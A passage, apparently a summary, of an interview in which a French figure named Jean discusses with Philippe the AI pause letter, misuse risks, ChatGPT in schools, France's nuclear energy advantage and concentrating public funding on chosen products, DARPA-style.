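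The letter does not support this. It asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate people's jobs, and it called for independent audits and for liability when AI causes harm. Jean could support most of that list, but she objects to the pause and to the idea that AI might exterminate humanity.

She also told Philippe that she does not fear AI, only people who would develop it with bad intentions. But misuse by such people is one of the ways researchers worry AI could lead to catastrophe. A capable system could help them attack a power grid or make a weapon, even if it had no goals of its own. Accidents can also happen without bad intentions, as she knows from the Facebook case.

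Jean was calmer about ChatGPT. When some institutions wanted to ban it, she argued that schools should get used to it and perhaps change how they assess pupils, while still teaching the basics. People who learned their multiplication tables can sense that a calculator result is wrong before they can explain why, and she thinks a machine will never have that intuition. She was more concerned that schools would adapt at different speeds and widen the gap between social classes. Philippe replied that a revolution can also create opportunities for people without money or connections, and she admitted she had not thought of that.

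Much of the rest of their conversation was about helping French companies compete. Jean thinks the countries that control their energy will gain most from AI, which favours France because of its nuclear power stations. She also wants ministries to hire advisers who have built AI systems, and she named the engineer Victor Storchan as an example. Storchan helped conduct the interview, according to a note at the end.

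Jean wants France to stop spreading public money across small grants and to concentrate it on chosen products, partly through government orders, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. She said Google and SpaceX would not be where they are without such support, although SpaceX owes more to NASA's contracts than to DARPA. She conceded that she might not have received her own public funding under a stricter system.
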